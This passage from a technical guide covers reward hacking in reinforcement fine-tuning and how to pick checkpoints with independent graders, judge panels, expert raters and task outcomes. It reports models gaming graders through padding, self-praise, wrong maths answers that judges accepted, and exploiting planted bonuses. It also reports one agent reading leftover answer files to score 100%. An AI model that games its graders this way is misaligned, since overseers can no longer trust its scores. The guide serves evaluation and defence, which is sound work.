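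Even an exact score can favour a hacked model if the test cases suit its strategy. The researchers tested the models on real access policies, where citing many features happened to work well. The hacked model's precision tied for the lowest of any version, but its combined score, 0.779, was the highest, so a customer who looked only at the combined score would have chosen it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. The training grader was a judge model that saw the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and estimated whether the final answer was right. The next table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter model over 150 steps, measured on 200 held-out problems. The gap is the rise in the judge's acceptance rate minus the change in accuracy.

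| Judge model | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 42 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 56 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 69 |

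The gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranged from 12 to 45 points under four of the same judges. The wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge still accepted it.

Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points on 500 new problems, so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, and might not have improved under any grader in 150 steps. However, its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges but not with the correct reward.

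These runs also show how a customer could mistake a change in sampling for progress. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings of judge and model. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from random samples becoming more like what was already the model's most likely answer, and the accuracy of that answer hardly changed. Customers should therefore test checkpoints with the sampling settings they will use in deployment.

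### When the gap opens

Wang measured the speed of hacking with a fooled fraction, which is 0 when the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training and 1 when it accepts all of them. The fraction took an average of 13 to 49 steps to reach 0.3, depending on the pairing. Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family, but size was a poor predictor across families. Late in training, the fooled fraction for the smaller model was 0.37 under the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 under the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 under the 7B OLMo judge.

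How often the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one before training was a better guide. Judges that did this well ended up less fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings, although the 95% interval ran from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang also showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger ones partly fooled it. A second judge from another family would have caught many of these errors, but not all.

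Quality took longer to fall in the rubric runs. Sonnet's score peaked near step 240 in Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run and near step 200 in the science run. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel score peaked at step 250 in the 7B medical run under the weak grader, at step 200 for the 14B model and at step 400 for the 32B model.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in the grader, which made the start of hacking easier to observe. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. The score without the bonus serves as the independent score. They marked the onset of hacking at the step when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common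 among high-scoring answers.

Eight runs trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking began in six of them. It began at step 68 with a bonus for blessing phrases, and at steps 91 and 116 with bonuses for particular words. It began later with a formatting bonus, at step 301, and with the two self-praise bonuses, at steps 460 and 478. In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the flaw in the reward.

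The researchers link these differences to what the model was already writing. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, so training for quality discouraged it. The features that the model exploited earliest appeared about equally often in good and poor answers. The pattern is plausible but comes from only six runs.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a similar case in maths, in which researchers planted a flaw that made a judge accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. In one run, the model began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. In another, the model produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

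Training can only reinforce a trick that the model has tried, so a grader may look reliable for hundreds of steps before hacking starts. In the CHERRL runs, neither self-praise flaw took effect until after step 400.

On benchmarks for the tasks they had trained on, the six hacked CHERRL models also scored 3.0 to 11.3 points lower than models trained without the planted flaw, and four scored lower than the untrained model. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a judge model to compare answers, did not reliably reveal the damage. One of the self-praising models scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 after clean training.

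### When the gap stays small

The training and panel scores moved closely together with the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, which is the clearest example of a small gap. In Wang's runs, the 7B Qwen judge's acceptance rate rose by 11 or 12 points while accuracy stayed level, so it is only a partial example.

Some graders with obvious errors also did no measurable harm. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with a grader that had an outdated copy of the access policy, missing one rule. By the end of training, its scores were more than 0.3 too low, yet the models' true scores were 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as after exact training. Training with a language-model judge, tested in a single run, produced a model with a true score of 0.865.

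These graders mostly ranked answers correctly even when their scores were wrong. Before training, the researchers showed each grader pairs of prepared explanations and measured its error rate, which was how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The error rate was 2% to 4% with the outdated policy and 21% for the grader that encouraged padding. In the original runs, damage grew with the error rate, and generous graders did more than twice as much damage as harsh ones at the same rate. Generous graders were again more harmful in the second set of runs, but the numbers in the fitted rule no longer applied.

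Random errors were more harmful. When the grader misread each feature 5% of the time, the final true score was 0.821, close to the result of exact training. At 15%, one run ended at 0.678 and another at 0.648, both below the starting score of 0.731. That grader was underrating the answers, so a training score below the true score doesn't prove that the model is improving.

### An exploited grader on OpenAI's service

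OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial for developers, describes reward hacking in a hosted fine-tuning job. The model had to read a description of a patient and name the most likely outcome in one phrase. OpenAI trained o4-mini on 100 questions and tested it on another 100. The training grader was GPT-4.1, prompted to give credit for synonyms, related diseases and shared words.

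The model began to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the right answer was "aspirin", it might give a dose and add a second drug. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points, which OpenAI attributes to padding rather than better clinical accuracy. OpenAI gives no independent score for this run, so the exact gap is unknown.

OpenAI rewrote the grading prompt to give less weight to shared words, added examples of good and bad answers, and trained again. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.719 on the test questions, compared with 0.667 for the original o4-mini, but the grader that measured this 5-point gain had also supplied the reward. OpenAI had kept an older string-matching grader that was not part of that reward, and the score from that grader "didn't improve much". OpenAI expected this because the older grader gives higher scores for exact wording. That explanation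 is reasonable, but the gain still has no independent support.

The tutorial's score counts add to the doubt because they are hard to reconcile with a 5-point rise in the average. In the first of three test passes, 39 of the fine-tuned model's 100 answers scored in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 for the original model. OpenAI used another of its models, o3, to refine and spot-check the grader, and says that review by medical experts is essential. An expert review of both models' answers could have settled whether the second run improved anything.

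### The runs side by side

These results do not give a rate that customers should expect. The researchers often chose weak graders or planted flaws to study hacking, and they trained small models, usually once per setting. Their runs lasted at least 150 steps, while OpenAI's sample job lasted 20. GPT-4o-mini is also a poor grader by current standards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, the small models GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria, close to the strong grader's 92%.

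The rows below are not directly comparable because the studies measured the gap and the onset differently and used different numbers of answers per step. Where a study did not report the best intermediate checkpoint, the last column compares the final model with the starting one, which gives a lower bound on the loss.

| Runs | Gap | Onset | Quality lost by taking the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
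| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | Panel rejected 65% (medical) and 75% (science) of new credits by the end | Medical quality peaked at steps 200–250 | 1.5 points on HealthBench |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong grader | Panel rejected 15–28% of new credits, with no upward trend | None clear | 0.3 points on HealthBench |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B medical | Difference between graders grew from 29 to 44 points | About step 240 | About 3 points |
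| Yang and colleagues, 8B science | Difference between graders averaged 37 points late in training | About step 200 | 21.5 points |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, grader that rewards padding | Final score 27 points too high | Padding clear within 50 steps | At least 6 points in the first run |
| Wang, maths judges | 11 to 69 points | Steps 13–49 | At least 0 to 31 points |
| Wang and colleagues, six hacked CHERRL runs | Up to 0.5, the size of the planted bonus | Steps 68–478 | At least 0 to 8 points |
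| OpenAI, first model grader | Training score rose by up to 20–30 points through padding | Not reported | Not measured |

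## Choosing the independent grader: another model, experts or task outcomes

A grader that did not supply the training reward can still share parts with the one that did. Both may use related judge models, or the same grading prompt, rubric, reference answers or parser (the code that finds the answer in the model's output). A fault in a shared part affects both scores in the same way, so comparing them will not reveal it. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and replacing only the judge model leaves any other shared parts in place.

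### What the two graders may share

The table shows what each shared part could hide in Copernicus's security questionnaire.

| Shared part | Errors that stay hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Misread answers | Both graders read "yes, once the audit is finished" as "yes" |
| Reference answers | Wrong or outdated answers | The policy changed in March, but the reference answers did not |
| Rubric | Anything the criteria leave out | The explanation is accurate but runs to two pages |
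| Grading prompt | Anything the prompt does not show the judge | The explanation contradicts the label |
| Model family | Mistakes that related models have in common | Both judges accept a confident claim that the policy does not support |

The parser can decide the score, though people rarely think of it as part of the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which a judge model rated code from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no ratings, and the parser recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the broken instructions. A different judge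 model could easily have produced the same result with those instructions and that parser.

One of Wahi's contract-review tasks had faulty reference answers. Software had converted human reviewers' decisions into labels, and it marked a clause compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the model under test correctly pointed out that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge marked it wrong. The system then deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions to improve its score. A person who read the contract would have rejected that deletion, but a second judge using the same labels would have approved it.

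Customers can test the parser by having someone write a second one from the task description without looking at the first. They can test the reference answers by having another person label a sample of prompts from the source documents without seeing those answers. They can also check that the grading prompt gives the judge everything a human would need, which in the questionnaire means adding the question and the label. The rubric is harder to check, because even a judge that applies it perfectly will reproduce its omissions.

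### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the rubric matters. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader, whose training and panel scores had moved closely together, and compared its final checkpoint with the untrained model on 500 questions. The same three judge models preferred the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when they were given each question's rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

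On 432 of the questions, a majority of the judges picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the majority with the rubric chose the trained checkpoint, while the majority without it chose the untrained model. The opposite happened on only eight. The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Final checkpoint |
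|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics were part of the reason. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the criteria for including content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

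However, the judges without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their scale for correctness also counted errors, giving the lowest mark to five or more, so a longer answer would score worse than a shorter one even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no correlation between the proportion of an answer's claims that were wrong and how many of the criteria for including information it met. The second comparison therefore applied a different standard that penalised length fairly heavily, and no human experts checked which standard was closer to their own.

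The disagreement was smaller on questions from HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Answers to those questions had grown less, to about 3,400 characters, which is a likelier explanation than the one the researchers give, HealthBench's more balanced criteria. The judges giving these ratings never saw the criteria.

A customer can use both comparisons to find the fault. If a stronger judge with the same rubric rejects what the training grader credited, the training grader is misapplying the rubric and needs replacing. If the stronger judge agrees with the training grader but judges without the rubric prefer an earlier checkpoint, the rubric probably omits something, and the customer has to decide whether the omission matters. For Copernicus, whose staff must read every explanation, two pages of accurate detail might be worse than two sentences. A stronger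 training grader reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science runs, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one.

### Judge models

A judge model can score many checkpoints on hundreds of prompts, so it is often the only independent grader that can cover a whole run. It suits open-ended answers whose quality is visible in the text. It is less reliable when quality depends on facts it cannot check or on what would happen if someone used the answer.

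Judges also tend to give higher scores to well-presented work. One of Wahi's judges gave a well-organised program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program would run out of memory and crash. The human expert gave it 1. The same judge gave another 4 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to look harder would probably not have helped, because it had found the error-handling code but misinterpreted its effect. This bias can distort checkpoint selection if training makes the answers look more professional.

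**Related models.** Judges may also favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked them. The judges did not know who had written each answer. Showing them the writers' names reduced the bias by about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models rate sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognise. The judges' preference for their own sets disappeared when they worked without labels. When the sets had labels, the judges scored those marked as their own higher and those marked as another model's lower, whether or not the labels were true. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the bias in ordinary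 answers comes from the text itself. Customers should hide the source of each answer but shouldn't expect this to remove the bias.

The effect can be small or even reversed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often each judge chose answers from its own family with how often other judges chose them. The difference in win rate was +3.8% for a Gemma judge, +2.6% for a Llama judge and −2.8% for a Qwen judge. Earlier research reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models that behave like them, so choosing a grader from a different developer may not be enough.

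This bias affects the choice of checkpoint only if it differs between checkpoints. For example, if training moves the answers towards the style of the training grader's family, a judge from that family might overrate later checkpoints. A judge related to the model being trained might instead overrate the untrained model, whose answers are closest to the judge's own. The size of either effect is uncertain because these studies compared different models, not checkpoints from one run. Still, a judge unrelated to both the model and the training grader avoids the obvious risk.

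A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but does not correct mistakes that all its members make. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against medical and science experts, the same judges had macro-F1 scores of only 79.4 to 81.3. The two measures are not directly comparable and came from different sets of answers, but the contrast suggests that the judges differ from experts on many of the same criteria. Combining their verdicts gave 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, slightly below the best single judge in each subject. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences among the experts, since the researchers note that human graders agree with one another at about this level.

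The voting rule also affects which mistakes the panel makes. Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 10% of met ones, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote would reduce both error rates to 2.8%. If all three had to accept a criterion, the panel would wrongly accept only 0.1% of unmet criteria but wrongly reject 27.1% of met ones. Real judges share errors, so the benefit of a majority vote is smaller.

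Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it estimates reward hacking conservatively, which is useful in an audit. Their panel score also required unanimity, but a majority vote or an average is usually better for ranking checkpoints, because unanimity lets the strictest judge veto every criterion. Each judge's score is also worth recording separately, because if the judges disagree about which checkpoint is best, the choice may depend on the judge.

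Before relying on a judge, a customer should compare its verdicts with those of experts on answers that nobody used to adjust the judge's instructions. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 directories of code until it gave the same rating as senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, which included those 15, it matched 51.9% of the reference ratings. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

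Some of this drop may reflect the difference between human and model ratings, rather than how well the judge predicted human ratings. Engineers rated only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the other 39. Even so, a judge adjusted until it fits a few examples will look better on those examples than on others.

The 51.9% agreement came from the last of six versions of the judge's instructions. Tighter definitions and extra rules had not helped, and agreement across the 54 directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over the first five versions. The sixth required the judge to write its reasons before its rating. This change is sensible and easy to try, but the improvement was only five directories over the fifth version and three over the original.

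Public leaderboards are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models on maths problems. A language model wrote 1,024 answers to each problem, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from progressively larger sets. The researchers plotted the reward and the true quality of the selected answers as selection became stronger, then calculated

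degree of over-optimization = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

One study tested 16 ways of building a benchmark for reward models to see which ones predicted over-optimization. One design followed the maths section of RewardBench, a well-known leaderboard, and paired a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. Scores on it explained between 1% and 3% of the variation in over-optimization. Another design gave each problem three correct and three wrong solutions from a range of models, and required a reward model to score every correct one above every wrong one. Scores on that benchmark explained 84% to 94% of the variation.

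The difference arose partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well on the original pairs by preferring short answers. Rewriting the human solutions in a machine's style and drawing the wrong answers from several models both made the benchmark more informative. Kim and colleagues warn against pursuing the highest possible correlation, because the benchmarks that best predicted over-optimization did not always best predict how well a model trained with reinforcement learning would perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the models trained with it.

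Both studies concern graders that a model is optimised against. An independent grader is under much less optimisation pressure, so a leaderboard may be a better guide to choosing one. The studies' findings about test data still apply, so a customer should calibrate the judge on several good and bad answers to each prompt, taken from different checkpoints and similar in length and format.

How a judge's errors change during training also matters more than its overall agreement. If a judge overrates an early checkpoint by 4 points and a late one by 10, it adds 6 points to the apparent improvement, however often it agrees with the experts. The customer should therefore calculate the judge's average error separately for each checkpoint in the calibration sample.

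### Expert raters

Experts can apply standards that nobody wrote into the rubric and recognise errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. They suit tasks where a plausible answer may be wrong in ways that other models also miss. But they are slow, and because they judge an answer by reading it, they may miss a fault that appears only when someone acts on it.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues used a judge model and experts at different stages of the project. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to write research plans, with an unchanged copy of it as the training grader. Each research goal came with a rubric extracted from a published paper. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from another developer, scored the checkpoints on validation goals with the same rubrics. The training score kept rising, but Claude's score began to diverge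 from it at about step 120. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, and the researchers chose the checkpoint from step 100.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared this checkpoint with the original model on 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes for each assessment, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original. It did better at meeting the stated requirements (77%) and designing sound investigations (73%), but worse on clarity (44%) and feasibility (36%).

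The experts' judgment of feasibility supports one of Claude's findings. During training, Claude's scores for efficient use of money and effort fell, while the training grader's scores rose. The experts' ratings also show that the chosen checkpoint, step 100, was better than the untrained model. But the experts never compared it with later checkpoints, so their ratings don't show that Claude picked the best one.

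Of the three judges, Claude also agreed least with the experts. When it compared the plans using guidelines like the experts' but without the rubrics, it matched the expert majority on 50% of goals. GPT-5-Thinking matched it on 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 74%, and a majority vote of all three judges on 69%. The margins of error were about 10 points because there were only 100 goals, but the panel was apparently no better than its best member, and nobody could have identified that member without the experts.

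The judges disagreed more in other subjects. On goals from recent preprints, Claude preferred the trained model's plan 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 65% for Gemini. The medical results were similar. These checkpoints were also selected using Claude's rubric scores, so the rubric may have mattered as much as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison.

**Agreement between raters.** Raw agreement can be misleading when one model wins most comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

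kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who each prefer the trained model in 70% of pairs would agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agreed on 75%, kappa would be about 0.40. Gemini and GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts almost equally often, but Gemini's kappa was lower (0.27, compared with 0.44) because it chose the trained model more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Claude's kappa was 0.08.

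The experts also often disagreed with each other. All three preferred the same plan on only 33 of the 100 goals, 31 for the trained model and two for the original. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model 70% of the time, regardless of the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Ties may have reduced the actual number, but one expert's verdict on a goal is evidently a poor predictor of another's. The average over 300 assessments is much more informative than a single verdict.

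A customer should therefore have several experts rate some of the same answers, and measure how well the experts agree before they discuss their ratings. Low agreement may mean the instructions are vague, or that the experts want different things from the model. More ratings will reduce the effect of random disagreement but will not settle what the customer wants.

Experts should not know which checkpoint produced an answer, and the customer should randomise the order of the answers. Otherwise, someone who helped to train the model might favour the latest version. This blinding is imperfect if the checkpoints' answers have recognisable patterns, such as long lists of headings, but editing the answers to hide these patterns would change what the experts are rating.

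Experts should also give an overall preference before they see the rubric. If they only mark its criteria, their grades will miss whatever the rubric omits. Goel and colleagues' experts were lenient when marking criteria, and often accepted one if the plan addressed it at all. The judge models agreed with only 22% to 49% of these acceptances, so even a shared rubric left much open to interpretation.

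### Task outcomes

An outcome is what happened when someone used the answer, or what later turned out to be true. For example, a support ticket stays closed, an editor accepts a suggested change, or a test confirms a diagnosis. Outcomes can reveal faults that every reader missed. But they can also depend on many things besides the model's answer, so they need as much scrutiny as a judge does.

The quickest way to use outcomes is to test the checkpoints on old cases whose results are already known. The customer can then test any number of checkpoints without waiting for new results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the value of this for a model trained on legal reasoning. The table gives the model's training reward and its accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints.

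| Training step | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Choosing by reward would have selected the least accurate of the three. Accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions fell 43 points during training. The final model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a judge that favored professional style might have missed the decline.

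Old cases can be used to grade a checkpoint only if the result does not depend on who answered. A patient's disease, for example, is the same whichever model reads the notes. But if a support agent's reply resolved a ticket last year, Copernicus can't tell from that whether a checkpoint's different reply would have resolved it.

Tool-using models may also find the recorded answers. One of Wahi's contract-review agents scored 100% on 47 cases by reading old result files left in its workspace. In a clean environment without tools, it scored 68.1%.

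**Live use.** When the outcome depends on the model's answer, the customer has to put checkpoints into use to measure it. LMArena, which runs a public site where people vote between two models' answers, did this in an experiment described in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The researchers used each of nine reward models to select preferred answers to 8,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of selections, put the resulting models on the site and collected 12,190 votes. The votes served as an independent measure of which reward model had produced the best language model.

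In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) say that training a model fully and then testing it is the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, so they looked for cheaper tests that could predict the result. A customer could do something similar on a smaller scale by running one live comparison and checking which judge model would have predicted the winner. But users' votes in such a comparison are closer to preferences than to outcomes, since a user may vote for a convincing answer that is wrong.

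Outcomes from ordinary work can also be slow, noisy and ambiguous. A diagnosis may take months to confirm, by which time the customer may have replaced the model. Whether a ticket stays closed depends heavily on the problem and the person who reported it, so a moderate difference between checkpoints can be hard to see. A ticket may also stay closed because the person has given up, even though the problem remains, and an editor may accept a suggestion because checking it would take too long, rather than because it is good.

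Confounding means that something other than the checkpoint explains the difference between two checkpoints' results. If Copernicus used one checkpoint in June and another in July, and the July questionnaires were easier, the second checkpoint would look better. Randomly assigning each questionnaire to one of the two checkpoints over the same period solves this. Selective confirmation in medicine would remain a problem, because doctors order more tests for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the confirmed cases may include too few of the patients whose disease everyone missed.

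The customer also has to check how the software records each outcome. Wahi's faulty compliance labels came from real decisions by human reviewers, but software introduced the error when it converted those decisions into labels. The simplest protection is to read a small sample of the original records.

### Matching the signal to the task

Many customers will need more than one signal. They can use a judge model to narrow a run's checkpoints to two or three, then choose between those using expert review or a live test. The table lists suggested starting points for common tasks.

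| Task | Suitable independent signal | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding and data extraction | Known answers or hidden tests | Use a separately written parser and recheck a sample of the answers |
| Agents that use software tools | State of the system after the task | Run the agent in a clean environment that contains no answers |
| Short answers based on documents, such as security questionnaires | Labels from staff who know the documents, with a judge model for the explanations | Hide the existing reference answers from the staff |
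| Long explanations in medicine or science | Cross-family panel, both with and without the rubric | Calibrate it against experts and check whether it overrates long answers |
| Research plans, legal advice and other specialist work | Blind comparison by experts | Have several experts rate the same answers |
| Diagnosis and forecasting | Past cases with confirmed results | Check which cases never received confirmation |
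| Customer support and drafting | Randomised live test of two or three checkpoints | Count reopened tickets and later corrections |

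## Scoring the checkpoints and picking one

To choose a checkpoint with an independent grader, the customer fixes the rules before training, saves checkpoints during it, and afterwards scores them all on the same new prompts. The main risks are mistaking a lucky score for a better checkpoint and changing the rules after seeing the scores.

### Before training

The customer first writes down which independent grader it will use to pick the checkpoint, including the judge's exact version, its grading prompt and the parser. It then sets m, the smallest gain that would make a fine-tuned model worth deploying. On the questionnaire's scale from 0 to 1, Copernicus might set m at 0.05, equivalent to five more fully correct answers in every hundred.

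The same document should contain the decision rule. A workable one has two steps:

1. On the selection set, choose the earliest checkpoint whose independent score is within one standard error of the best.
2. On the final test set, compare that checkpoint with the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning. Deploy the checkpoint if the 95% confidence interval for its gain lies above zero, and otherwise keep the base model.

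The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gain.

Without a written rule, people can usually find a plausible reason to prefer the checkpoint they already like. To prevent this, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, froze their settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage and stored a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files. For most customers, a dated document held by a colleague would be enough.

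The customer also sets aside the selection set and the final test set, neither of which may overlap with the training prompts. Near-copies count as overlap, so if several clients send Copernicus almost the same question, all the versions should go into the same set.

The base model needs a good prompt too, or fine-tuning will get credit for gains that clearer instructions could have achieved. For Copernicus, the prompt should define the three labels and show a few good explanations. The customer should refine it on training questions, not on the selection set. In its fine-tuning skill, a set of instructions for coding agents, Microsoft likewise tells users to evaluate the base model first and not to deploy the final checkpoint blindly.

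### How many prompts to use

Some prompts are hard for every checkpoint. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes most of this variation, because the customer can subtract one score from the other on each prompt and analyse the differences. If s is the standard deviation of these paired differences, the number of prompts needed is

n = 7.84 s² / m²

With this many prompts, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of m. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

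| Standard deviation of differences | To detect 0.10 | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31 | 125 | 348 |
| 0.30 | 71 | 282 | 784 |
| 0.45 | 159 | 635 | 1,764 |

For pass-or-fail scores, s depends on how often the two models get different results. If they differ on 20% of prompts and the true gain is 0.05, s² is 0.20 − 0.05², so s is about 0.44 and the customer needs about 620 prompts. For partial-credit scores, the customer can estimate s by running the base model with two different instructions on a few dozen training questions. Fine-tuning will probably change the results more than switching instructions does, so it is sensible to round s up.

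*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general formula behind this one and works through an example that calls for 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727.

Part of s comes from chance, since a model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces only this part. Suppose s² is 0.09, of which 0.03 comes from real differences between prompts and 0.06 from chance. Averaging four answers per prompt from each model would reduce s² to 0.045 and halve the number of prompts needed. Miller advises against reducing s by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, because this changes the model under test.

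Questions that arrive together carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because ten questions from one client's questionnaire may all depend on the same paragraph of the policy. Miller recommends treating each group as a unit when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. At that ratio, a customer would need about nine times as many questions to bring the standard error down to the smaller figure.

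Some graders only pick the better of two answers, which gives a win rate instead of a score. It takes about 194 comparisons to tell a true win rate of 60% from 50%, and about 780 to tell 55% from 50%.

The formula applies to the final test set, where the customer runs one test chosen in advance. The selection set can be somewhat smaller because no checkpoint has to pass a test on it, but its scores will be noisier, so the customer will more often pick a worse checkpoint. Testing all six checkpoints of a run against the base model on the same set would require a stricter threshold for each test, which would raise the number of prompts needed from 282 to 436.

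A null test can show whether the standard errors are realistic. The customer collects two batches of answers from one checkpoint and compares them as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so a measured difference of more than two standard errors is a warning that the standard errors are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test in its design, and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The null test won't reveal the problem with grouped questions, because the checkpoint is as good at any given group in one batch as in the other.

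### During training

Six to ten checkpoints spread evenly over the run are usually enough to show quality rising and then falling. The first should come early, because the model being trained substantially fooled the weakest judges in Wang's maths experiments within a few dozen steps. A service that ranks checkpoints by training score tends to delete the early ones, so the customer has to save them while the job is running, by pausing it or copying each checkpoint.

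There is no need to look at independent scores during the run unless the customer has adopted a stopping rule that uses them.

### Scoring and reading the answers

After training, the base model and every checkpoint answer all the selection prompts, using the sampling settings planned for deployment. The customer removes anything that identifies the source of each answer, shuffles the answers, and has the independent grader score them all with one version of the judge. If each checkpoint were scored as it appeared, over several weeks, a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the model. The training grader should score the same answers so that the customer can see where the two graders disagree.

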